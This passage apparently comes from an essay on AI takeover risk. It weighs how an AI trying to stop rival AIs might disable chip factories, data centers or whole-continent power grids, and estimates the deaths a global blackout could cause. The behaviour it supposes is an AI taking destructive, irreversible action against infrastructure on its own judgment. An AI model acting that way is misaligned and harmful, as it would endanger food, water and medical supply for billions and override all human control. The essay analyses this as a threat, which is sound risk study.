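An AI that prevented rivals by breaking things people need could cause an enormous number of deaths without trying to kill anyone. The number would depend heavily on what it broke.

Losing the factories that make advanced AI chips would hurt the economy, but people lived without those chips until recently. Losing the big data centers would be more dangerous, because hospitals, banks and delivery companies rely on many of them too. Losing electricity across whole continents would be far worse, because it would stop pumps, refrigerators, fuel supplies and the factories that make nitrogen fertilizer, which helps grow roughly half the world's food.

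Estimates of such deaths can be much too high, as the early ones for Iraqi children under sanctions probably were. But Iraq could still import food and spare parts. If the whole world lost power, no country could supply them. If only 1 percent of people died, that would be about 80 million deaths, more than ten thousand times as many as in the 2026 war with Iran.

An AI that still depended on the grid would have its own reason to leave it running. Once it had built separate power stations, it would need at least a slight preference for human survival to choose a more careful method than a blackout. Shutting down chip factories and collecting existing chips might prevent rivals almost as well, in which case a slight preference would be enough. But collecting chips takes time, and an AI that believed, rightly or wrongly, that a rival was only weeks from completion might cut the power everywhere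 at once.
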